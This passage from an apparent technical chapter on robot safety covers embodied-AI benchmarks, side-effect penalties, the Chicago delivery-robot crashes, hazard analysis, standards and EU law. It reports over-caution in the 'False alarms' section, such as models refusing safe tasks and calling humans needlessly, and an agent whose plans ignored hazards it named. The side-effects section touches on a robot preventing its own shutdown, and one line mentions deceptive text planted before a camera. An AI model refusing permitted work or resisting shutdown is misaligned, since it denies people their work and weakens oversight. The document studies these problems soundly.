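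Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores among existing models, with all parts correct in 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra chose an inadequate next step or inadequate precautions in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified the risk and selected the right type of response. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 20.2% of such cases. When the right response was to refuse, the corresponding figures were 1.9% for GPT-6 Astra and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

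Current models almost always refuse a command they recognise as harmful, at least in tests, but this is a recent improvement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests from 2024 and 2025 in which models rejected only 5 to 10% of hazardous household instructions, and even models with strong perception refused almost nothing. Carrying out a legitimate task safely is harder than refusing a harmful one, and a model's correct description of a hazard is weak evidence that it can do the task safely.

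The EmbodiSafety scores have two weaknesses. GPT-5 graded the written answers, though it agreed with human experts about 93% of the time. Many of the answers can also be guessed from the wording, since GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image tasks right from the instruction alone and 50.3% when it could also see the image.

A robot can put the coffee pot on the burner, as instructed, and knock into something else on the way, so researchers have to score its movements. SafeVLA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Fan and colleagues, checks recordings of simulated robots against safety rules that must hold throughout the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that learned policies with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of runs. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

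These figures show that task success is a poor measure of safety, but they do not show that the robots had identified the hazards they ran into. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes a more direct example, an agent that discussed the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but did not account for them in its plans. Sinha and colleagues call this reasoning-action misalignment and distinguish it from a failure of execution, as when a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but grips too hard and crushes them.

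Models therefore do not always avoid the hazards they can name, and developers have begun to directly test the decisions that control a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to act, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it also tests whether the model triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails.

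### False alarms, slow answers and missed objects

In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Leading models are still prone to this kind of caution. In EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5 did not go ahead with 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were already safe, and went ahead with 4.6% of those that needed some intervention.

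Suppose one household task in a hundred is hazardous and these rates apply. In 1,000 tasks, the robot would respond to nine or ten real hazards and needlessly restrict about 490 harmless tasks. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, since the researchers wrote their questions to be difficult. But even a tenth as many would outnumber the real hazards five to one, and people who get that many false alarms soon stop paying attention.

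Safety training can make a robot too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. In the sequences tested, the model never went ahead when it should have intervened, but it restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks. It also called for a human in 55.6% of the cases in which the robot could have recovered on its own, up from 7.1% before the training. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging requests for help by how much uncertainty they remove, how long they take and how much they burden the person.

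The time a model takes to process an image limits how fast a robot can safely drive. The vision-language model in CORE takes 4.1 seconds per image, during which the delivery robot would travel about 6 m at 1.5 m/s. If a hazard first becomes visible to the camera at 4 m, the robot can drive at no more than about 0.9 m/s if it is to receive the model's output and stop in time. If the hazard comes into view just after the model has started on an earlier image, the wait doubles and the limit drops to about 0.5 m/s.

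A smaller version of the model answered in 2.2 seconds, but the share of correct limits on 100 images fell from 88% to 75%. Another model took 26.6 seconds to reason and also got 75%. Jindal and colleagues found a similar trade-off: small, fast models were generally less accurate than large ones. They also asked models to find the last moment in a video at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for the delivery robot to travel more than a metre.

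Missed objects are the hardest of these problems to fix, because the robot has no indication that anything is wrong. In the same 100 images, CORE's model correctly identified the unsafe regions 85% of the time. Looking again may not correct a mistake, because a sign that is hard to make out in one image is usually hard to make out in the next. If mistakes were independent, three looks at a hazard would leave only a 0.3% chance of missing it all three times. In some of CORE's simulated failures, the model recognised the limit too late to stop the robot from crossing it. People may also mislead a robot on purpose, for example by placing deceptive text in view of its camera.

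For now, these models are best used as an extra layer of protection. Google DeepMind designed its robotics models to stop work when somebody enters the robot's operating area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A delivery robot could let a vision-language model add restrictions, such as keeping away from a row of cones or keeping its lid shut near a toddler, but not let it relax the stopping distances or force limits. If the model then missed a hazard, the robot would be no more dangerous than without the model.

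## Damage to property and infrastructure

A planner can treat damage to property much like injury, using the loss from damaging each object in place of the injury's severity. But that loss is harder to specify than the severity of a collision with a person. A bump that leaves no mark on a brick wall can shatter a pane of glass, and a robot can't always tell from camera images what an object is made of. Some tasks also require contact, such as pushing open a garden gate. And an object's value depends on its owner, since a vase that costs $20 to replace may be all that its owner has left from a grandparent.

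### Repair costs and no-go zones

The simplest approach is to give each kind of object a repair cost. Suppose a delivery robot can save 20 seconds by squeezing past a $10 flowerpot, with a 1% chance of breaking it. The expected damage is 10 cents. If the company values the robot's time at $30 an hour, 20 seconds are worth about 17 cents, so the robot squeezes past. Over 1,000 such deliveries, it would break about ten pots. The company can pay for them, but the owners never agreed to have their property put at risk to save the robot time.

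The software may also misjudge how much damage a collision would do. On 21 May 2024 an empty car from the robotaxi company Waymo hit a wooden telephone pole in Phoenix while pulling over in an alley. It was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and the poles stood level with the road instead of on a kerb, according to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could occur if the perception software gave a pole "a low damage score". The report does not define the score, but it was presumably an estimate of the damage from a collision.

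A designer can instead use a map to mark areas the robot must not enter. This requires no prices, and because the areas don't move, the robot needs only the short stopping distance for fixed obstacles. But the map has to be complete. According to Waymo, a collision also required a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, and nothing else near the pole to make the car steer clear. The company corrected both the software and the map for all 672 cars.

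Gates and chains are harder to map because people open and close them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and at least 16 collisions with such barriers, including seven cited by the US road safety regulator and nine more that Waymo reported to it. The report attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers. Waymo says an update it had already released in November 2024 made them much less likely. Nobody was hurt, but the report gives injury to people, rather than damage to gates, as the safety risk.

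In a home, both approaches require someone to list everything the robot could damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls writing out all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

### Penalising side effects

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but may not think of the electrical socket or the walls. They suggested penalising change to the environment in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the idea this form:

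task reward − λ × (difference from a baseline state)

λ sets how much reward the robot should give up to avoid a unit of change. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh that penalty. The few seconds that another robot saves by walking through a vase should not.

The choice of baseline can change the robot's behaviour completely. Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for moving a vase that the cat is about to knock off a shelf. At the table, a child is eating the last slice of cake and will finish it in five minutes. The robot's score covers ten minutes, and λ is 1. If the vase is whole in the room but broken in the baseline, or the other way round, the difference counts as 2 points a minute. For the cake, it counts as 1 point a minute. The designer can choose from three baselines:

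- The starting state is the room as it was when the robot began.
- The inaction baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and counts the resulting difference only once.

| What the robot does | Score with starting state | Score with inaction | Score with stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
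| Moves the vase and leaves the cake | 5 | −10 | 8 |
| Moves the vase and takes the cake away | 10 | −15 | 7 |
| Moves the vase, then breaks it a minute later | −13 | 8 | 6 |
| Nothing | −25 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot does best by taking the child's cake, because an eaten cake counts as a change. With the inaction baseline, it can ignore the cake, because the child would have eaten it if the robot had done nothing. But the vase would also have broken, so the robot does best by saving it, collecting the reward and then smashing it. The robot keeps the vase intact and leaves the cake alone only with the stepwise baseline.

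Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot penalised for any departure from the starting state would resist changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues later produced two kinds of bad behaviour in simulation. One agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, and another rescued a vase from a belt and then put it back on. The stepwise baseline comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

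The stepwise baseline also has problems. If the robot puts a vase where the cat will reach it in a minute, the vase is still whole just after the action, so the software has to simulate what happens next. Doing nothing may also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing. Because the baseline is then a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

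The cake example also relies on somebody having assigned points to the vase and the cake, so it has the same problem as the list of prices. Researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring the options that the robot's actions remove. The simplest measure is whether the robot can still return to the baseline. It can't do so after breaking one vase, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore average the loss of reachability over every possible state of the world, so that more damage means a larger penalty.

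Turner and colleagues use a set of side goals and measure how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the total score the robot could still achieve on side goal i. Turner and colleagues generated the side goals at random, so they need not involve vases, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a simple test. Breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once. However, λ still needs to be set carefully, because when it was above 1, their agent never completed a task that ended the run.

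This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that a robot about to be switched off could otherwise prevent the shutdown without penalty. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty also applies to useful improvements the robot makes.

Both teams tested their penalties only in gridworlds, simulations on a small board of squares. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their exact measure is impractical in anything more complex because it compares all pairs of states. Turner and others later used a version of their penalty in SafeLife, a more complex simulated environment, and *Be Considerate* (2021) reports that it worked well there.

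In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have the robot learn the penalty for side effects from people, who can tell it that breaking a vase is a mild side effect on carpet but a severe one on a hard floor. In their simulated city, avoiding damage to grass raised route cost by about a third, though that estimate is imprecise. They also simulated most of the human feedback and left user studies for future work.

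Penalties for side effects remain largely untested on physical robots. A real robot would have to predict what nearby people and animals would have done without it, whereas a simulator can compute this directly for a simple grid environment. So far, the research has been more useful for identifying flawed objectives than for giving manufacturers a penalty they can use.

### Two broken bus shelters in Chicago

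Chicago's City Council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022, and by May 2026 about 100 robots from two companies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, were operating there. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood. According to Popular Science, video showed the robot almost halfway past the shelter when it veered into the panel. It stopped among the broken glass, backed up several feet after a few moments, and drove away with glass falling from its lid.

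Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter, near North Avenue and Larrabee Street. The companies said nobody was injured in either crash (Fox Business, *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*).

Serve first said it was investigating, would pay for the repair, and had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. Coco said its robots had never hit such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries and had a top speed of about 5 mph (8 km/h).

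Both companies later gave fuller explanations in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article republished by the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three sensors that normally back one another up had all failed at once. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had decided to steer through the shelter to get around a post. Coco had announced a new visual positioning system less than two weeks earlier, but told Popular Science that the cause was unrelated to the robot's location.

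If these accounts are right, better glass detection would have addressed the Serve crash but perhaps not the Coco one, where a person chose the route. A no-go zone around each shelter would probably have prevented both, provided that it also applied to the operator and the robots' location data was accurate. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, even if the way looks clear. Serve makes its robots slow down near shelters, which reduces the force of a crash but does not prevent one if the robot still cannot detect the glass.

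The repair bill does not reflect the danger to people. Someone sitting behind the panel could have been cut, and the Serve robot shed glass along the pavement as it left. According to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, both shelters had new glass by the Wednesday after the crashes, but some shards were still lying nearby. A planner should therefore add the expected harm from shards to the repair cost of a breakable pane. That harm can be much larger than the repair cost when somebody is waiting for a bus. The robot should also stay put after breaking glass until a person can clean up the shards.

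### Why robots miss glass

Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. Most of the light that hits clean glass passes through or bounces off at an angle, as from a mirror. The sensor may then measure the distance to something behind the glass, or get no reading, and the robot's map shows open space. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali et al., 2025) reports that a similar infrared depth sensor, facing a pane almost squarely, picks up a small bright spot with nothing around it.

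Cameras struggle to detect glass for a different reason. An image of a pane mostly shows whatever is behind it or reflected in it. Dirt makes glass easier to see. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, said in the republished article that shelters collect dirt and snow over the winter, and that rain can then make the glass transparent again.

This may explain how three sensors could fail together. If all three rely on light, they can all miss clean glass at the same time, so they may protect the robot little better than one would.

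Ultrasound is a useful addition because sound does not pass through glass. Hopkins and colleagues combined an ultrasonic sensor with a depth sensor on a 280-gram drone. When they carried the drone towards a pane by hand, it detected the glass 96% of the time head-on and 83% of the time at 5 degrees from head-on. With objects behind the pane, the rates fell to 80% and 41%. The 5-degree rate was still 41% with the ultrasonic filter switched off. A robot driving alongside a shelter meets the glass at an angle much further from head-on, so one forward-facing sensor of this kind would probably not be enough.

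*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera to find glass panes and lidar to locate their frames, then marks the glass on the map as an obstacle. Over 2.1 km of driving, a wheeled robot using the system mapped 82% of the glass with an ordinary camera view and 85% with a panoramic one, compared with 61% for the best earlier method they tested. The system also wrongly blocked much less free space. A robot that detects glass everywhere will stop moving. Because the system still missed about one-sixth of the glass, a map of known shelters remains useful.

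### Blocking the way

Robots can cause disruption without damaging property. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago's Lincoln Park filmed several Coco robots clustered on the pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made the robots all reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Robots can also cause disruption by stopping when uncertain. Fortune (2025) describes a Serve robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat.

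A fallback that is safe for one driverless car, such as stopping, can block traffic across a district when a shared fault triggers it in a whole fleet. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach, and the company blamed an overloaded mobile network. The city's fire department had by then recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way. In December 2025 a power cut in the city knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions.

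Robots that get in people's way can also injure them. A Chicago man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches, Government Technology reports. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, but later processed a claim for him.

Most side-effect penalties would miss the harm a robot does by blocking someone's way. As *Be Considerate* points out, Krakovna and colleagues measure which states the robot can still reach. A robot parked across a wheelchair ramp can drive off at any time, so it loses almost no options by this measure, even though a wheelchair user may have lost the only way onto the pavement. A penalty for obstruction has to count other people's options, including how long they have to wait.

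### People before property

Most people would agree that avoiding injury matters more than avoiding property damage, but this principle does not settle how likely or how serious an injury must be to outweigh the damage. Suppose a hospital robot's brakes fail on a ramp. It will wreck a $200,000 scanner unless it steers into an empty corridor, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone's shin.

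If preventing injury always ranks above preventing property damage, the robot has to hit the scanner to avoid even a small chance of bruising someone. That amounts to paying $200 billion for each bruise avoided, which no hospital would do. A weighted sum of the two harms avoids this result, but if it gives injury too little weight, the robot could risk breaking someone's hip to avoid scratching a car.

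A designer can instead treat very small risks of injury as equal and have the robot choose the option likely to do the least damage to property, as with the ties described earlier. The threshold for "very small" should depend on how severe the injury would be. A one-in-a-million risk may be negligible for a bruise but not for a death, especially if a fleet faces the same choice thousands of times.

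The robot's software needs to classify damage correctly. Wrecking a hospital's only scanner could delay a patient's diagnosis, and breaking a traffic light or blocking an ambulance could also endanger people. The planner should count these consequences as risks to people before it applies any ranking of harms.

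## Hazard analysis, standards and law

Manufacturers use a risk assessment to turn the general aim of doing as little harm as possible into requirements that an inspector can check, such as that a delivery robot must stop within 17 cm from a speed of 0.5 m/s. In the assessment, they list the robot's hazards and decide what to do about each. Standards do part of this work in advance for each type of robot, and from January 2027 EU law will add duties for self-driving machines.

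### One row of a risk assessment

ISO 12100, the machine-safety standard that defines harm and hazard, also sets out the procedure:

1. State the limits of use, such as where the robot works, how fast it travels and who may be nearby. They include misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as children climbing on the robot.
2. List the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
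3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability.
4. Decide whether the risk is tolerable.
5. If it is not, reduce it and repeat the assessment, since a protective measure can create a new hazard.

Designers have to reduce risk in a fixed order. They first make the design itself safer, then add safeguards such as sensors and guards, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. A rounded edge protects everybody without depending on a sensor that can fail or on people noticing and understanding a warning.

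Here is one row of such an assessment, set out vertically, for the delivery robot meeting a child at a blind corner. The corner and the child's speed are made up.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limits of use | Public pavements, people of all ages, up to 1.5 m/s |
| Hazard | The robot's moving mass |
| Hazardous situation | A four-year-old runs out from behind a hedge at up to 2 m/s |
| Possible harm | A blow to the chest or head, then a fall onto concrete |
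| Severity | Serious: a 60 kg robot hitting a child dummy at 3.1 m/s gave a 32% chance of serious chest injury |
| Probability | Children seldom appear at that moment, but a child who does can hardly avoid the robot |
| Design | Rounded front with a deep, soft bumper |
| Safeguards | Speed limit of 0.5 m/s near the corner, and a scanner that triggers a stop when anything comes within 1.1 m |
| Information | A warning sound before the corner, and a list of blind corners for the operator |
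| Remaining risk | The child runs into the stationary robot and falls |

The distances come from the passive safety formula for a robot that holds its speed. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would have to detect the child 2.8 m away, but the hedge prevents this. At 0.5 m/s, it would need only 1.1 m, provided it takes the corner wide enough to see that far.

Near a mapped blind corner, the robot must drive no faster than 0.5 m/s, detect a child-sized object at 1.1 m, and stop within 17 cm of detecting it. A tester can now check each of these requirements. However, the speed limit does not work at unmapped corners, and the warning sound may increase the risk, because a four-year-old might run towards it.

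### Encounters outside the robot's task

Engineers usually list hazards by going through the robot's task and asking how each part could go wrong. For a delivery robot, the parts are loading, driving, crossing roads and opening the lid. This method can miss hazards that aren't part of the task, such as a dog's lead stretched across the pavement, and a hazard that isn't listed gets no safeguard.

In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) call such encounters non-mission interactions and argue that they may make up most of what an autonomous robot must handle. They found the same gap in earlier robot studies. The RobuWalker, which helps people stand up and walk, can drive itself across a room to its user, but its published hazard list covered only normal operation and left out everything else that might be in the room. Another team used HAZOP, a method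 that applies prompts such as "more", "less" and "late" to each function, to study a therapeutic robot for disabled children. This analysis also considered only the planned tasks. Dogramadzi and colleagues suspect that one reason for the gap is that researchers at the time tested personal robots in mock homes from which they had removed most real hazards.

A hazard missing from the analysis can also matter in court. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, UK law requires a manufacturer to show objectively that a harm was not foreseeable, that further measures were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside its responsibility. It would be hard to show that harm involving a dog on a pavement was not foreseeable.

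Their method, environmental hazard analysis, starts from the robot's surroundings instead of its task. Analysts survey the surroundings and use a new set of prompts to ask how the robot could interact with things unrelated to its mission. On a market day, a survey of the delivery robot's pavement would turn up dog leads, low awnings, trailing cables and melting ice, and each would get its own row. The researchers tried the method only in several small trials at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. They accept that no analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards, because nobody can set limits on a robot's surroundings or on what will happen during its working life.

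In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, from the remote operator down to the brakes. They then ask how each command could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | In Tallinn, on Starship's account, software misread a red light, so nothing told the robot to wait at the kerb |
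| Given when it causes harm | The Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The delivery robot brakes for the child only when contact is unavoidable |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | In Chicago, the Serve robot stopped after breaking the glass, then drove off shedding shards |

Any of these can happen without a part breaking. The Cruise car carried out its pull-over manoeuvre as designed, so a list of component failures would not have included the manoeuvre. For each unsafe command, analysts look for possible causes and write a constraint, such as the earlier rule about staying still after a collision. The diagram also includes people, so the analysis can cover a remote operator who steers a robot through a bus shelter.

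STPA does not estimate probabilities, and it still depends on what the analysts can imagine. They will think of the dog's lead only if they ask why the planner might treat a blocked path as free. STPA works well alongside a survey of the pavement, because analysts can list the objects found there and then use STPA to work out how the robot could respond badly to them.

### Failure rates for safety functions

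Many rows in the hazard analysis end with a safety function, such as a scanner, a controller and a brake that together stop the robot. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades these functions by performance level, from a to e. The level depends mainly on the average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
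|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The designer finds the level a function needs by judging whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could avoid the harm. For the child at the corner, a serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of avoidance lead to level d. If children came round the corner all day, exposure would be frequent and the function would need level e.

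The rates apply to one function on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run ten hours a day accumulates about 3.65 million hours a year, so at the upper end of level d it could have three or four dangerous failures a year.

A safety laser scanner suits this system because it applies a simple rule. If enough light returns from inside a set zone, the scanner triggers a stop, whatever the object is. The remaining risk is mostly that a part breaks. Manufacturers can measure how often parts break, duplicate the important ones, and have the scanner test itself and stop the robot when it finds a fault.

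A learned detector can miss a child even when its hardware works perfectly, perhaps because the child is wearing a dinosaur costume absent from the training data. The number of such misses depends on whom the robot meets rather than how many hours it has run. If 20 people an hour step into the robot's path and the detector misses one in 10,000, there will be 0.002 misses an hour on average, which is 2,000 times the ceiling for level d. To get under the ceiling, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in 20 million. The comparison is rough, because a broken scanner endangers everybody until someone notices, while a missed detection endangers one person. It also assumes that the miss rate is constant, but the rate can change when the robot moves to another district or gets new software.

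This is a good reason to have the scanner trigger the stop and use the learned detector only to slow the robot down earlier. But a performance level does not cover things the scanner cannot detect. A level d scanner still cannot detect anything behind the hedge, may miss clean glass, and may pass its beam under a dog's lead.

### Standards by place and machine

The applicable standard depends on where the robot works and how it stays upright. The dates in the last column matter because two of the four main documents were still drafts when last listed and a third was about to change.

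| Standard | Machines and places | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks in warehouses and factories | Current edition from 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes, shops and other non-industrial places | 2014 edition, with a revision awaiting final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
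| IEC 63281-2-2 | Autonomous delivery vehicles on public roads and in public-access spaces | Unpublished in May 2026, with publication listed for 18 August |

ISO 3691-4 requires performance level d for the function that detects people in a driverless truck's path. The standard suits sites where the owner can mark routes, train staff and keep the public out. Trucks in public zones fall under other standards.

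Balancing robots, which include most humanoids, had no standard of their own. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the British standards body BSI's page for comments on an ISO proposal, explains why the existing standards do not fit. ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, makes a wheeled cart safer but may make a humanoid fall on someone nearby.

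ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* should fill this gap. It covers robots with any number of legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced, and leaves the integration of whole applications to a second part. It does not cover humanoids in shops or homes, so their manufacturers have to look to standards such as ISO 13482.

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and that it implicitly treats a public space as no more hazardous than a household or an office. They say public spaces are different because of crowds, social norms about matters such as personal distance, and people who misbehave.

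Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) describe an imaginary airport accident in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*. A humanoid robot taps a woman on the shoulder to get past, and she turns and knocks it off balance. It throws out its arms to recover, hits a passer-by and topples towards a powered wheelchair, which jerks out of the way and rolls over an elderly person's foot. Both machines behave roughly as their safety software was designed to, yet the person with the worst injury was using neither of them. The example shows why a standard written for one robot and one user at a time can miss harm in a crowd.

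The revision seems to address the criticism only in part. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the new edition, covers professional as well as personal service, and its main additions concern cybersecurity, lifts and wearable robots. None of the main changes it lists concerns crowds, social norms or misbehaviour. It does have a clause on people's awareness of robots, and a footnote contains an instruction for manufacturers to consider whether certain safety distances taken from other standards suit children and elderly people. ISO's later listing for the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, again mentions physical contact between people and robots but not public spaces.

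Delivery robots have a separate standard. The 2024 draft excludes autonomous cargo vehicles that fall under IEC 63281-2-2 and gives no requirements for road traffic. IEC's *Safety requirements and test methods for autonomous cargo e-transporters* (2025) describes a standard for vehicles that deliver goods without a driver on board, mainly on public roads and in places such as shopping malls and airports. This is much closer to what Salvini and colleagues asked for, but it doesn't cover robots that patrol or guide visitors.

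### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary, but when a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally linked to a law, EU authorities presume that the product meets the matching legal requirements. From 20 January 2027, the relevant law will be the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies directly in every member state, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, an overview from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Unlike ISO 12100, the regulation protects domestic animals and property where appropriate, as well as people.

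The text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, contains several requirements for autonomous mobile machinery:

- It must either work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. The risk assessment may call for both.
- It must carry out its safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor has given it an order.
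- A steering failure must not affect its safety.
- Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous or unforeseen situations, and it must not run while that function is off.

A delivery robot cannot operate behind a fence, so it has to detect the people and objects around it. The regulation does not specify a distance or detection rate, which makes the standards especially important.

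The regulation allows supervisors only to start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. If such a rule had applied in Chicago, the Coco operator could not simply have overridden the robot's obstacle detection. The shelter might still have broken if the robot had failed to detect the glass. The regulation treats a person who steers by remote control as a driver, under separate rules.

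The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess before sale. Two of them cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", either as separate components or built into a machine. This wording clearly includes a detector that keeps learning after delivery. Most detectors are trained on data and then frozen before sale, and it is less clear whether the wording includes these. The risk to a child in the robot's path is the same in both cases, so it would make sense to assess both.

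### How the AI Act now fits

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of the act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate AI Act assessment.

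Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' position uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The system gives no warning, and there is no record to show the driver whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

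Their worry about records is reasonable, but the transfer to the Machinery Regulation does not itself cause the delay. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. The forklift will also have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules from January 2027, including, if it drives itself, the rule on detecting people. The greater danger is that the Commission will write the new requirements late or make them weaker than the originals.

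Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition clearly covers emergency braking, because it includes any component meant to prevent risks to people or property and any whose failure would endanger them. It should also cover a learned route planner if a bad route can put the robot in front of a bus, although a manufacturer might argue that the planner serves only efficiency.

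### A speed limit in Pennsylvania

In the US, much of the law on pavement robots comes from the states, and it mostly regulates how companies operate the robots. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 allows delivery robots of up to 550 lb (250 kg), not counting cargo, to use pavements at up to 12 mph (19 km/h). The robots must give way to pedestrians, and the operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. The act does not require an outside body to assess how the robots detect people.

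A police officer can check a speed limit with a radar gun, whereas a European inspector has to work through a manufacturer's technical file. But the 12 mph limit is very high. A robot moving at that speed, with the same brakes and reaction time as the delivery robot, needs more than 8 m to stop. If it is also at the maximum weight, it has over 50 times the delivery robot's kinetic energy. The limit is also faster than the speed used in any of the crash tests with the child dummy.

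A company can drive its robots below the legal speed limit, and the insurance requirement gives it some reason to. But for bystanders, such a system works mainly after an injury has happened. The parking attendant who fell in Arizona in September 2023 was still suing in July 2026.

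## Proof, simulation and physical tests before release

A requirement such as stopping within 17 cm after detecting a child protects the child only if the robot meets it. Engineers can prove that it does from a mathematical model, check it in simulation, or test the real machine. They usually need all three, because a proof covers only what is in the model, a simulator can differ from the world, and physical tests are too slow to reveal rare failures.

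### From a written requirement to a proof

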